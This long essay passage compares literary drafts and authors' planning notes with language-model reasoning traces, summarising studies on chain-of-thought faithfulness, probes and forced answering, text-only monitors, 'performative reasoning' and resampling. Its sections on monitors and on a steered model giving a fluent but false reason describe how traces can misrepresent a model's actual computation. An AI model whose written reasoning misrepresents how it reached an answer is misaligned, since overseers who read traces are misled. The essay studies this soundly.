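A writer working on paper has a corresponding choice between crossing out a word to leave a gap and writing a new word over it. The saved states of such a diffusion model are closer to drafts than a standard trace is, because each is a version of the whole text and a critic can compare them. Deleting a token also removes more of its influence than crossing out a word does for a writer. Kafka could remember the *ich* he had crossed out, but the diffusion model predicts from the current state of the text, so a deleted token can affect the result only through other tokens that the model chose while it was there.

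### Notes to self

A reasoning trace resembles an author's planning notes more than any other kind of manuscript. A draft of a novel gradually turns into the novel, but a model finishes its trace and then writes the answer afresh, often in a few lines. Like planning notes, the trace helps to produce the final text without being an early version of its sentences.

In *Modern Manuscripts* (2014), Dirk Van Hulle makes a good case for treating such papers as part of a writer's thinking. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that thinking does not take place only in the head. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as memory. Van Hulle applies this idea, the *extended mind*, to writers' notebooks and drafts. He also repeats a conversation, quoted by Clark, between the physicist Richard Feynman and the historian Charles Weiner.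 Weiner called a batch of notes a record of work Feynman had done in his head, and Feynman objected: "No, it's not a record, not really. It's working."

Van Hulle also cites Daniel Ferrer's view that a manuscript is a protocol for making a text, not a text itself. The writer is its first reader, and its arrows and marks are instructions for producing the next version. Neither scholar was writing about language models, but their ideas fit reasoning traces well, because each new token depends on what the model has already written and the trace is there for the model to use.

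Ian McEwan's planning note for *Atonement* has passages that could appear in a reasoning trace. Bekius and Van Hulle describe how he considered having Briony kill herself out of shame, so that her sister Cecilia would tell the story at 88. He then added "but she's dead!" and moved on, leaving both the rejected plan and the objection on the page. He had not yet decided what the crime would be, and wrote "even a murder" and "A rape?" before working out who the victim and the real rapist were.

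But writers can delete such notes. In his draft of *Roosevelt*, Bogaert typed a reminder to write about the afternoon rush, with a page reference to his notebook, and deleted it when he inserted the passage. By the end of session 289 he had dealt with all his notes to himself and deleted them. A critic who had only the later files would not know these notes had existed. Plans stay in a standard trace, so it is a fuller record than Bogaert's last file.

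But a writer's deletion is itself evidence, as a note in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd* shows. Melville was still revising the novella when he died in 1891. Near the end, a newspaper gives a false report of the events. Melville wrote this report early, before he had made Captain Vere a central character, and it omits Vere, who has Billy hanged and later dies of a wound. Melville noticed the omission and pencilled a note at the top of the leaf: "speak of the fight & death of Captain Vere". He never added the passage, and in his last round of changes he crossed out the note.

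Charles Mascia, in a chapter of Van Hulle's *Genetic Narratology* (2024), argues that Melville decided to keep the inconsistency. By then he had added a sentence about truth having "ragged edges", and an unreliable newspaper suited that idea. Mascia notes that the scholar Hershel Parker took the omission for an oversight. The crossed-out note makes an oversight less likely, because it shows that Melville saw the gap and later came back to his reminder. But he was old and often ill, and may have crossed out the note because he no longer had the strength to make the change.

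A model may likewise write that it should check a special case and then never do so. *ARBOR* has a category, subgoal abandonment, for dropping a task that was still achievable. But the model can't go back and cross out the plan, so unless it writes more about the check, a reader can't tell whether the model ruled it out or the plan just had no further effect on the text.

Being able to delete doesn't guarantee consistency either. Melville took a lieutenant off the court that tries Billy, but he is still there in the fair copy, and he speaks. This looks much like derive-after-prune, though Melville could have removed the lieutenant when rereading the manuscript.

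### State, explanation or thought?

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular comparison of a reasoning trace to a scratchpad fails because the two hold information differently. A person working on paper, as Feynman did, uses it to supplement memory, but the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one cycle of the model's computation to the next. In practice the software stores some of the model's internal activity to save time, but only what the model could compute again from the same text.

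Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning trace to the notes of a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and they can add only one word in each interval. They would write down whatever they needed for the next interval, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the calculation they did mentally. Levy and colleagues therefore call the trace a *state*, the computing term for the information that a process needs in order to continue. Unlike a log, a state need not describe what has already happened, and several different computations can lead to the same state.

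Their example is a program that produces the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, which begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program computes each number from all the earlier ones. To reach 42, it multiplies pairs of them and adds the results, 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The list contains every number the program needs for this, but it doesn't show the multiplication. A second program could add ten to each number when storing it and subtract ten when reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. By analogy, a trace may leave out most of the computation, and its words may function differently for the model than for a reader.

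The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute. The second is a possibility, since the example shows that a private code could work but doesn't show that reasoning models use one. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, but they leave the question open.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what people may infer from a trace. It sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: the stated steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the steps must include all the important causes, and the reasoning should be sound. The paper applies the last condition less strictly because a model can reason badly. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses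 13 a few lines later without comment. The model reached the right figure by some route that it did not write down.

To see how other researchers use traces, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the claims in 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, up to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues still recommend reading traces for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who treats a trace as an explanation to test it first.

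Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and urge researchers to stop describing these tokens as reasoning or thinking. They discuss a well-known passage in which DeepSeek's R1 model appears to have a sudden realisation and writes "aha". A person who says this has usually undergone an inner change, but they argue that the model has no lasting inner state to change, and that its next pass differs from the last only because the text now includes "aha".

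This is a fair objection to treating the word as a report of a feeling, but it doesn't show that the word is arbitrary. Something in the computation over the earlier text made "aha" a likely next token, and that could have been the detection of an error. Checking this would require measuring the model's internal activity.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. The group trained small models to find paths through mazes, using traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. Because A\* follows fixed rules, they could check every step that a model wrote. Valid traces were only loosely connected to correct paths. They then trained models on swapped traces, each taken from a different maze than the one in the question. These models did as well as those trained on correct traces, or better, and accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed the two kinds. So writing intermediate tokens can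 help a model even when their content has nothing to do with the problem.

That means a trace can help a model without making sense. The evidence is weaker for large reasoning models, which learned from human language before they learned to write traces, and whose makers did not train them on mismatched traces. Kambhampati and colleagues also exempt tool calls from their criticism, because a tool acts on the command it receives, so the command has a meaning outside the model. The edits an agent makes to a file would fall under the same exemption.

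### When does a written step constrain the answer?

One way to settle part of this dispute is to change a step and see what happens to the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did so with three fairly small open models. They call written reasoning *load-bearing* if it constrains what the model writes next and *decorative* if it doesn't. Their procedure had four stages:

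1. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly in several written steps.
2. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong option.
3. They deleted everything after the altered step and had the model continue from there.
4. They sorted the continuations into three groups. In *silent bypass* the model ignores the error and still gets the right answer, in *self-correction*, it points the error out and recovers, and in *error propagation* it follows the error to a wrong answer.

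Nobody can run this experiment on a dead author such as Kafka. The main test used Google's Gemma-2-9B and produced 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correct solutions. The table gives the share of continuations in which each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy on the same questions in brackets.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
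|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma nearly always ignored a false step in school maths but often followed one on harder questions. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning as the task gets harder for that model. Their original tests, however, used changed numbers in school maths and false statements elsewhere, so the kind of error might have caused the difference. To check, they tested the missing combinations. False statements in school maths misled Gemma only 6.5% of the time. Changed numbers in a hard set of arithmetic problems misled it 64.5% of the time, about sixteen times the rate for changed numbers in school maths.

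In Jia and Mu's combined analysis, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the kind of error accounted for 0.8%. These figures are less decisive than they look because Jia and Mu measured difficulty by ranking the sets of questions, so any other difference between the sets also counts as difficulty. A comparison within MMLU is more convincing because its questions share one format and received the same kinds of false statement. Error propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the subject "global facts".

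Some of the labels also depend heavily on how the labelling instructions were worded. A language model sorted the continuations that simple rules could not, and across four wordings of its instructions, the share of recoveries it counted as silent bypass rather than self-correction ranged from 4% to 89%. The figures for error propagation are more reliable. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error. On a random sample, however, they found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their figures for MMLU and school maths were 15% and zero. The order of the three sets stays the same, but the gap between them is probably narrower than in the table.

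A silent bypass doesn't prove that the original step was useless. The model could still see the question and the correct steps before the altered one, so it may have worked the step out again. The experiment shows only that the false step didn't determine the answer. A load-bearing step may also be unfaithful. Jia and Mu stress that they tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the text.

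The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill matters most here because it is the only reasoning model of the three. Gemma and Llama write out their steps when prompted. The DeepSeek model followed errors less often than either of them, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu think its training gave it a habit of checking, but add that their selection of longer solutions may have distorted the pattern. However, they altered steps in the worked solution this model wrote after its thinking section, not in the trace itself, so their figures do not show how much a false step in the trace would have changed.

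## Does a trace show when the model reached its answer?

Genetic critics usually date a decision by its first appearance on the page, which gives only the latest possible date, as with Kafka's first "K." Readers of reasoning traces may go further. If a model writes "so the answer must be B" two-thirds of the way through, they may infer that it reached B at that point, by means of the text above. Researchers can test that inference because they can record a model's internal activity at every token, and can stop the model at any point and make it answer.

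In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did both with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux spans 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

### Three ways to look for an early answer

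Boppana and colleagues cut each trace at many points. From the part before the cut, they tried to predict which option the model would finally choose, using three methods:

1. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. This one learned to predict the final answer from the activity over all the tokens so far.
2. *Forced answering* makes the model answer at once. The researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, and recorded how probable each letter was.
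3. A *monitor*, here the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option that the trace seemed to be heading for. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour any option.

The monitor stands in for a human reader. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text continues as if the question were open when the model is already confident. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative reasoning*. They measured only timing, not purpose, though the term suggests a show for an audience.

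A probe might succeed because it has learned to solve the questions itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on randomly assigned answers, and it did no better than chance. This check is weaker than it looks, because no probe could learn to predict random answers to new questions. Forced answering is better evidence, because it needs no probe and gave broadly the same results.

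### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate at the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and generally improved at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast with a *performativity rate*. They plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, smoothed the curves, took the difference between the slopes in each 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy climbs from 80% to 90% over the trace while the monitor's climbs from 10% to 90%. If position runs from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, and the rate is 0.7. A rate near zero means that each stretch of text improved both methods' accuracy by about the same amount.

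| Model and question set | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figure of 0.417 reflects how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's, not the share of R1's traces or tokens that were performative. The measure also misses any lag in the text that stays constant. If a probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor from beginning to end, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering did stay somewhat ahead.

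An early-stopping experiment suggests that R1's 0.012 is too favorable. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on these harder questions, much of R1's text came after its answer had become predictable.

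The contrast between easy and hard questions is also weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The probe may partly explain this, because Boppana and colleagues trained it only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, it predicted GPT-OSS's final answer correctly 51% of the time, compared with 68% for R1. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

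How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, the probe was accurate almost at once. This result fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps constrain the answer more when a task is hard for the model. It also suggests that, on the same question, a stronger model's trace will usually be a worse guide to when the model reached its answer.

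### Is an early answer an early decision?

A probe predicts what a model will answer, and its prediction can be right before the model has settled on an answer. For example, one question asked R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of option B before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

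The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe again predicted B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. If the trace had stopped at step 37, B would have looked just as settled as it did in the history question.

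Only the rest of the trace separates these cases, so a researcher who wants to say when a model committed itself has to use hindsight. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, do this openly. They force an answer after every step and define the commitment point *c* as the first step at which the forced answer is correct:

*c* = min { *t* : F(*q*, *s*₁, … *s*ₜ) = *a* }

Here *q* is the question, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the first *t* steps, F is the answer the model gives if it has to stop there, and *a* is the correct answer. The performative share of the trace is the number of steps after *c* divided by one less than the total number of steps. In a trace of eleven steps with *c* at step 4, that is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%.

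The definition is easy to apply but has odd consequences. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a lucky guess at step 1 would count as the commitment point even if the forced answer changed at step 2. A model that settles on a wrong answer has no commitment point. None of these researchers discusses literary drafts, but the definition carries the same risk as teleological reading.

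Parekh and Goyal limit their claim to what they call temporal faithfulness, or whether a model keeps writing once its answer is recoverable. They separate this from whether the written steps entail the answer and whether those steps caused it. They also trained models to write less after the commitment point. On a set of programming problems, the share of traces that their probe flagged as performative fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A simple length penalty shortened traces but raised the share to 37.4%, so shortening traces does not by itself make them less performative.

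*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering nine models and seven sets of questions. At each step, the researchers checked whether the model's internal activity gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the correct answer had yet appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied far more between question sets than between models, from 91.4% for one model on a set of logic puzzles to 4.4% for another on a set of planning problems. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal barely changed while the text continued. These figures support Boppana and colleagues' general finding, but they measure timing only loosely, because both checks look for the correct answer rather than the model's own. If a model were already confident in a wrong answer, the step would fail both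 checks and so count as agreement.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe reading their internal signals could usually predict whether they would call one. It scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. These results come from reading an internal signal, which is a weaker test than changing it.

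The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases with and without a tool call, and added or subtracted it while the models ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the question set and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A signal of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

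In one case a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without the added signal, the model noted that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With the signal, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but then wrote, "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", and used the tool to set the volume to 100. The researchers' signal caused this reversal, but in the trace it reads as a second thought about what the user wanted.

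That result shows that a trace can give a fluent reason for a decision that had another cause. The researchers kept adding the signal throughout the reasoning, so the result does not show that the models had reached their decisions before they began to write. The probe's early prediction also differed from its later one in up to a fifth of the unaltered cases.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives another reason for caution, arguing that a probe may pick up something more general than "my answer is A". On questions about anachronisms, for example, the relevant internal activity was linked more to words such as "impossible" than to either answer label. Similarly, a critic who knew that a novelist disliked happy endings could often predict a last chapter without learning when the novelist chose it. In the one reasoning model the paper examines, probes predicted the answer with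 some success, but altering the signal they read rarely changed the answer.

### Does "wait" mark a change of mind?

Words such as "wait" in a trace look like crossings-out in a draft. To find out whether they accompany real changes, Boppana and colleagues had their monitor mark three kinds of turning point in the traces: corrections of an earlier step ("No, that's wrong"), new insights ("Oh, I see now") and doubts about earlier reasoning ("Hmm", "But wait"). They then divided 522 of R1's MMLU-Redux traces into two groups. In 215, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, and in the other 307 it was below 90% at some point.

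R1's confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step and its other traces had 0.045, or about one every 50 steps compared with one every 22. GPT-OSS had more turning points, but the pattern was similar, with 0.053 per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the rest. Most turning points were doubts. Outright corrections were rare in both of R1's groups, at 0.001 and 0.003 per step.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points are genuine when they appear. In their abstract, they go further and say that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The table does not support this stronger claim. R1 still produced turning points in its most confident traces at nearly half the rate of the others. Its overall rate of 0.038 implies that the confident traces contained about one in seven of its turning points. The less confident group could also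 include traces without large shifts, such as one that stayed at 85% throughout. Easy questions could lead to both high confidence and few doubts without any particular "wait" marking a change.

If a "wait" marked a change in the model's answer, the probe's output should change at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, and checked whether turning points clustered within ten steps of them. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, doubts were twice as common in the steps after a jump as elsewhere, which would fit the answer changing before the doubt appeared in the text. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the jumps. The results also varied substantially with the chosen size of the window or jump, and the researchers found no consistent relationship.

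Frequent turning points in a trace are a modest sign that the question was difficult for the model. However, a single "wait" does not show when the model changed its answer, and a model can write "wait" without rejecting anything.

### Checking that confirms

R1 often keeps reasoning after it has reached an answer. Marjanović and colleagues give the example of a school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 quickly works out that the total is three. It then checks whether "half that much" refers to the blue fibre and decides that it does. It still rereads the problem and tries other interpretations, such as half of the total, but returns to three each time.

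Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how typical this is. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every place where a trace reached a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample judged 94% of these marks correct. More than 90% of the time, the answer stayed the same from one mark to the next. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of these steps.

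This later checking used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In most of these traces, the first answer is also the final one, so a reader who only wants to know what the model concluded can ignore much of what follows. Kang and colleagues' method cannot show whether the model had the answer before first writing it. It also misses any error that a model corrects before its first answer, so it probably understates how often models correct themselves.

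A check can be useful even when it confirms the answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, provided the second sum would have come out differently if the first had been wrong. Counting confirmations can't show whether that condition holds.

Not all of this rethinking is checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to separate steps that re-check an earlier result from steps that try a new approach or revise an assumption. Re-checks made up about 40% to 58% of the total, with larger shares on easier problems. Kang and colleagues likewise found that models returned to their answers more often on easier problems. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 repeated its own wording more on harder problems. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding, because a model can repeat itself many times while still looking for its first answer.

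Some repeated checking does read like real doubt. Marjanović and colleagues also describe R1 working out how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. Then it fixes one person's seat, gets 240, and tries to work out which figure is right. It returns to 240 in its thirteenth round of reconsideration, abandons a formula in the eighteenth, and gets 480 in the twentieth. A reader would naturally conclude that R1 had become unsure of the answer. The text alone can't show whether 720 remained its most likely answer throughout, but forcing an answer after each round would.

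Repeated checks may also be more useful as training examples than in the traces where they occur. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut at different points, from the first appearance of the correct answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored about four percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces showed the models more ways of solving each problem.

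### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found evidence in 2025 that a model can choose a word well before writing it. They studied rhyming couplets that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote without a reasoning trace. Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, explains the mechanism with a line that ends in "away". At the line break, before the model starts the next line, internal features linked to rhyming words such as "stay" become active. These features then influence the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line can end sensibly on one of those rhyming words.

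In Lindsey and colleagues' main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line. When they inserted an unrelated word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. So "rabbit" was influencing the second line before the model wrote any of it, even though the word appears last. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

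Later work shows that this kind of planning varies between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test, which requires a plan to influence both the rhyme and the words that prepare for it. It finds that models often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the Plan?* reports that researchers can change the coming rhyme in many models by altering the models' internal activity. This shows that the models can use such a signal when someone supplies it, but not that they normally do.

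Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, compares how the model writes with how he writes. In May 2025 he got the idea for a poem from a television drama in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. He chose the title, "The Sifter", within a couple of minutes and finished the poem three and a half months later. He then gave GPT-5 the same speech and asked for a poem of the same length, which it produced in seconds, in rhyming couplets. Two poetry experts, who did not know which poem was which, both identified the machine's. Holyoak attributes the difference to the emotion and experience behind his poem. One poem, judged partly by its author, is limited evidence for that, and his account of how GPT-5 rhymes comes from research on another company's model.

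Holyoak's record of the timing is more useful here, although it depends on his memory, on notes he made just after finishing, and on events with known dates. He chose a rhyme scheme that let him write the first three lines without choosing any rhyming words. He later needed a rhyme for "rake", found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and only then thought of "last year's first snowflake". In Claude's couplet the rhyming word came first and the line led up to it, whereas Holyoak had the rhyming sound before the word or the image.

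The poem ends with a newborn meeting his father's eyes. Holyoak's memory of this moment from his son's birth had stood out to him from the start, but he wrote the lines only in the last few days. A critic with only the manuscript would date the idea to those days, more than three months too late. Holyoak also recalls being unsure for much of that time whether the memory belonged in the poem, so the critic's date may well be right for his decision to use it.

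## What do unused alternatives show?

Writers' drafts often preserve wordings that were never published. Critics use them to learn how a text might have been different and, where the writer chose between wordings, what they preferred. A reasoning trace usually records a single route to an answer, but a researcher can restart the model from any point in the trace and collect other routes it might have taken.

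### Nine versions of a death

In 1979 the Polish poet Zbigniew Herbert agreed to write a book of prose for the German publisher Suhrkamp. Its title piece, *Attila's Betrothed*, was to be about Iusta Grata Honoria, a fifth-century Roman princess whom Attila the Hun claimed as his bride. The contract lapsed around 1983, but Herbert kept working on the piece until he died in 1998, leaving it unfinished. His papers contain nine versions of the last paragraph, which Mateusz Antoniuk compares in a chapter of the collection by Katajamäki and Pulkkinen.

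Honoria dies of an illness in all nine versions, but the details change. In the first she sinks into a void, "as if" mercy waited at the end, though Herbert adds that the void has no end. The third describes only her senses closing down. The fifth gives her a fever, a date in October and last words: "I had a wonderful life – I suffered." She dies without psalms in the sixth, but in the eighth a bishop has sent her to hear psalms in a church sacristy, where she dies and her soul sails towards "eternal communion with Him".

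Herbert wrote the ninth version in the neat hand he reserved for pages someone else would type, but he still revised it, replacing the label "Ending" with "Death". So even the tidiest version isn't a final text. Antoniuk adds that the order of the nine versions is hypothetical, because the loose leaves are undated.

The variants still show what Herbert was struggling with. He kept setting the language of medicine against the language of religion, and never settled how much hope to allow. Antoniuk finds the same tension in the drafts of Flaubert's story "A Simple Heart", whose ending Flaubert attempted eleven times. In one draft the old servant Félicité dies in hospital, but in the published version she dies at home, so critics can tell which ending Flaubert preferred. They can't tell whether Herbert preferred the psalms or the silence, because he didn't publish a version.

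Antoniuk explains this with an idea from Daniel Ferrer, who treats the world of a finished story as the real one and the worlds in its drafts as possible alternatives. Herbert left nine possible worlds but no finished version to establish a real one. They show the range of what he was willing to consider, but not which he would have chosen.

Smaller choices survive in the unfinished work. In the ninth version, Herbert wrote "Him" again and crossed it out. The word and the deletion are on the same leaf, so their order is certain even if the order of the leaves isn't. A critic can fairly say that Herbert drew back from the more Christian wording on that occasion, though he might have restored it the next time.

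Honoria's last two statements also end "To Peter Vujičić", an autobiographical poem Herbert published in 1992, where they appear in the masculine form. Antoniuk suggests that Herbert had been rehearsing his own death when he wrote hers, and concedes that nobody can confirm or refute this. He also takes the drafts to be earlier than the poem, which is probably right but hard to prove from undated pages.

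The author of a published work may not have made every choice in it. Gervytė (2025), in *The Author Husband, the Publisher Wife, and the Humble Servant Editor*, studies ten computer files for the Lithuanian writer Tomas Vaiseta's 2021 novel. Three of the files contain unused passages. But Vaiseta's wife, who was also his publisher, commented on the text, and an editor she employed marked changes in it, so Vaiseta may not have rejected every unused passage on his own.

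### Producing alternatives on demand

Nobody can ask Herbert for a tenth ending. A language model, however, can continue the same text as often as a researcher likes, and its continuations will vary. *Resampling* uses this to measure what a sentence in a trace does to the answer:

1. Take a finished trace and choose a sentence in it.
2. Delete that sentence and everything after it, and have the model continue to a final answer. Repeat this many times, often 100.
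3. Put the sentence back, delete only what follows it, and do the same again.
4. Count the answers in each set and compare them.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up lower, higher or the same. Partway through the trace, the model writes, "The second 20% is taken from the larger price."

| Final answer | 100 runs from just before the sentence | 100 runs from just after it |
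|---|---|---|
| Lower (correct) | 55 | 95 |
| The same | 40 | 4 |
| Higher | 5 | 1 |

The sentence raises the share of correct answers from 55% to 95%, which makes it a *consequential step*, one that measurably changes how likely the model is to reach a given answer. If the share had risen only from 94% to 95%, the sentence would be just as true, but the model would have reached the correct answer about as often without it.

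Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*(*a*) is the share of answer *a* before the sentence and *q*(*a*) its share afterwards, then

D = Σ *p*(*a*) × ln( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

D is zero when the two columns match and grows as they move apart. Here it is about 0.70.

A run that starts before the sentence may repeat the same remark in other words, and it then provides little evidence of what happens when the remark is missing. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore use for comparison only runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. They work with sentences partly to reduce computation, noting that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. Still, their traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs from each sentence would require more than 14,000 continuations of a single trace.

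Resampling can find steps that forced answering misses. In one example, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. Its chance of ending with the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, and the chance jumps. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the jump, because the model has only begun the calculation that leads to 19.

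*Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, an informal post on the LessWrong forum, applies the method to single tokens in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models. On an anatomy question, the model's success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% once it had written "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The token "anterior" had only a 14% chance of appearing at that point. A reader of the trace would see the model recall a fact, with no sign that it would usually have written something else there. The post's author picked the examples by hand and used only 20 runs per point, so the figures are rough and don't show how common such jumps are.

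### How often one token changes the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these jumps systematically in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They tested GPT-3.5, an older model that writes out its steps only when prompted, on about 30 questions from each of seven sets.

For each question they first had the model write one response, the base path. At every token they noted up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, substituted each one, and collected 30 continuations. A second model read off the final answers. They then combined the results into a distribution of answers for each position *t*:

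*o*ₜ(*a*) = Σ p(*w*) × P(*a* | *w*)

Here p(*w*) is the probability of token *w* at that position, and P(*a* | *w*) is the share of continuations after *w* that give answer *a*. The last step used a statistical model to search for positions where the distribution shifted abruptly and stayed shifted.

The clearest example is a question whose first step was to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From there, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. In its next step, the model falsely stated that she had appeared in a film. The model's confidence in its answer was nearly 100% when measured at the last token of the response, but about 40% at the first token.

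Some of these *forking tokens* look trivial. In one school maths problem, the leading answer depended on whether the model's next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

| Question set | Responses with at least one abrupt shift | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining letters from names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
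| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

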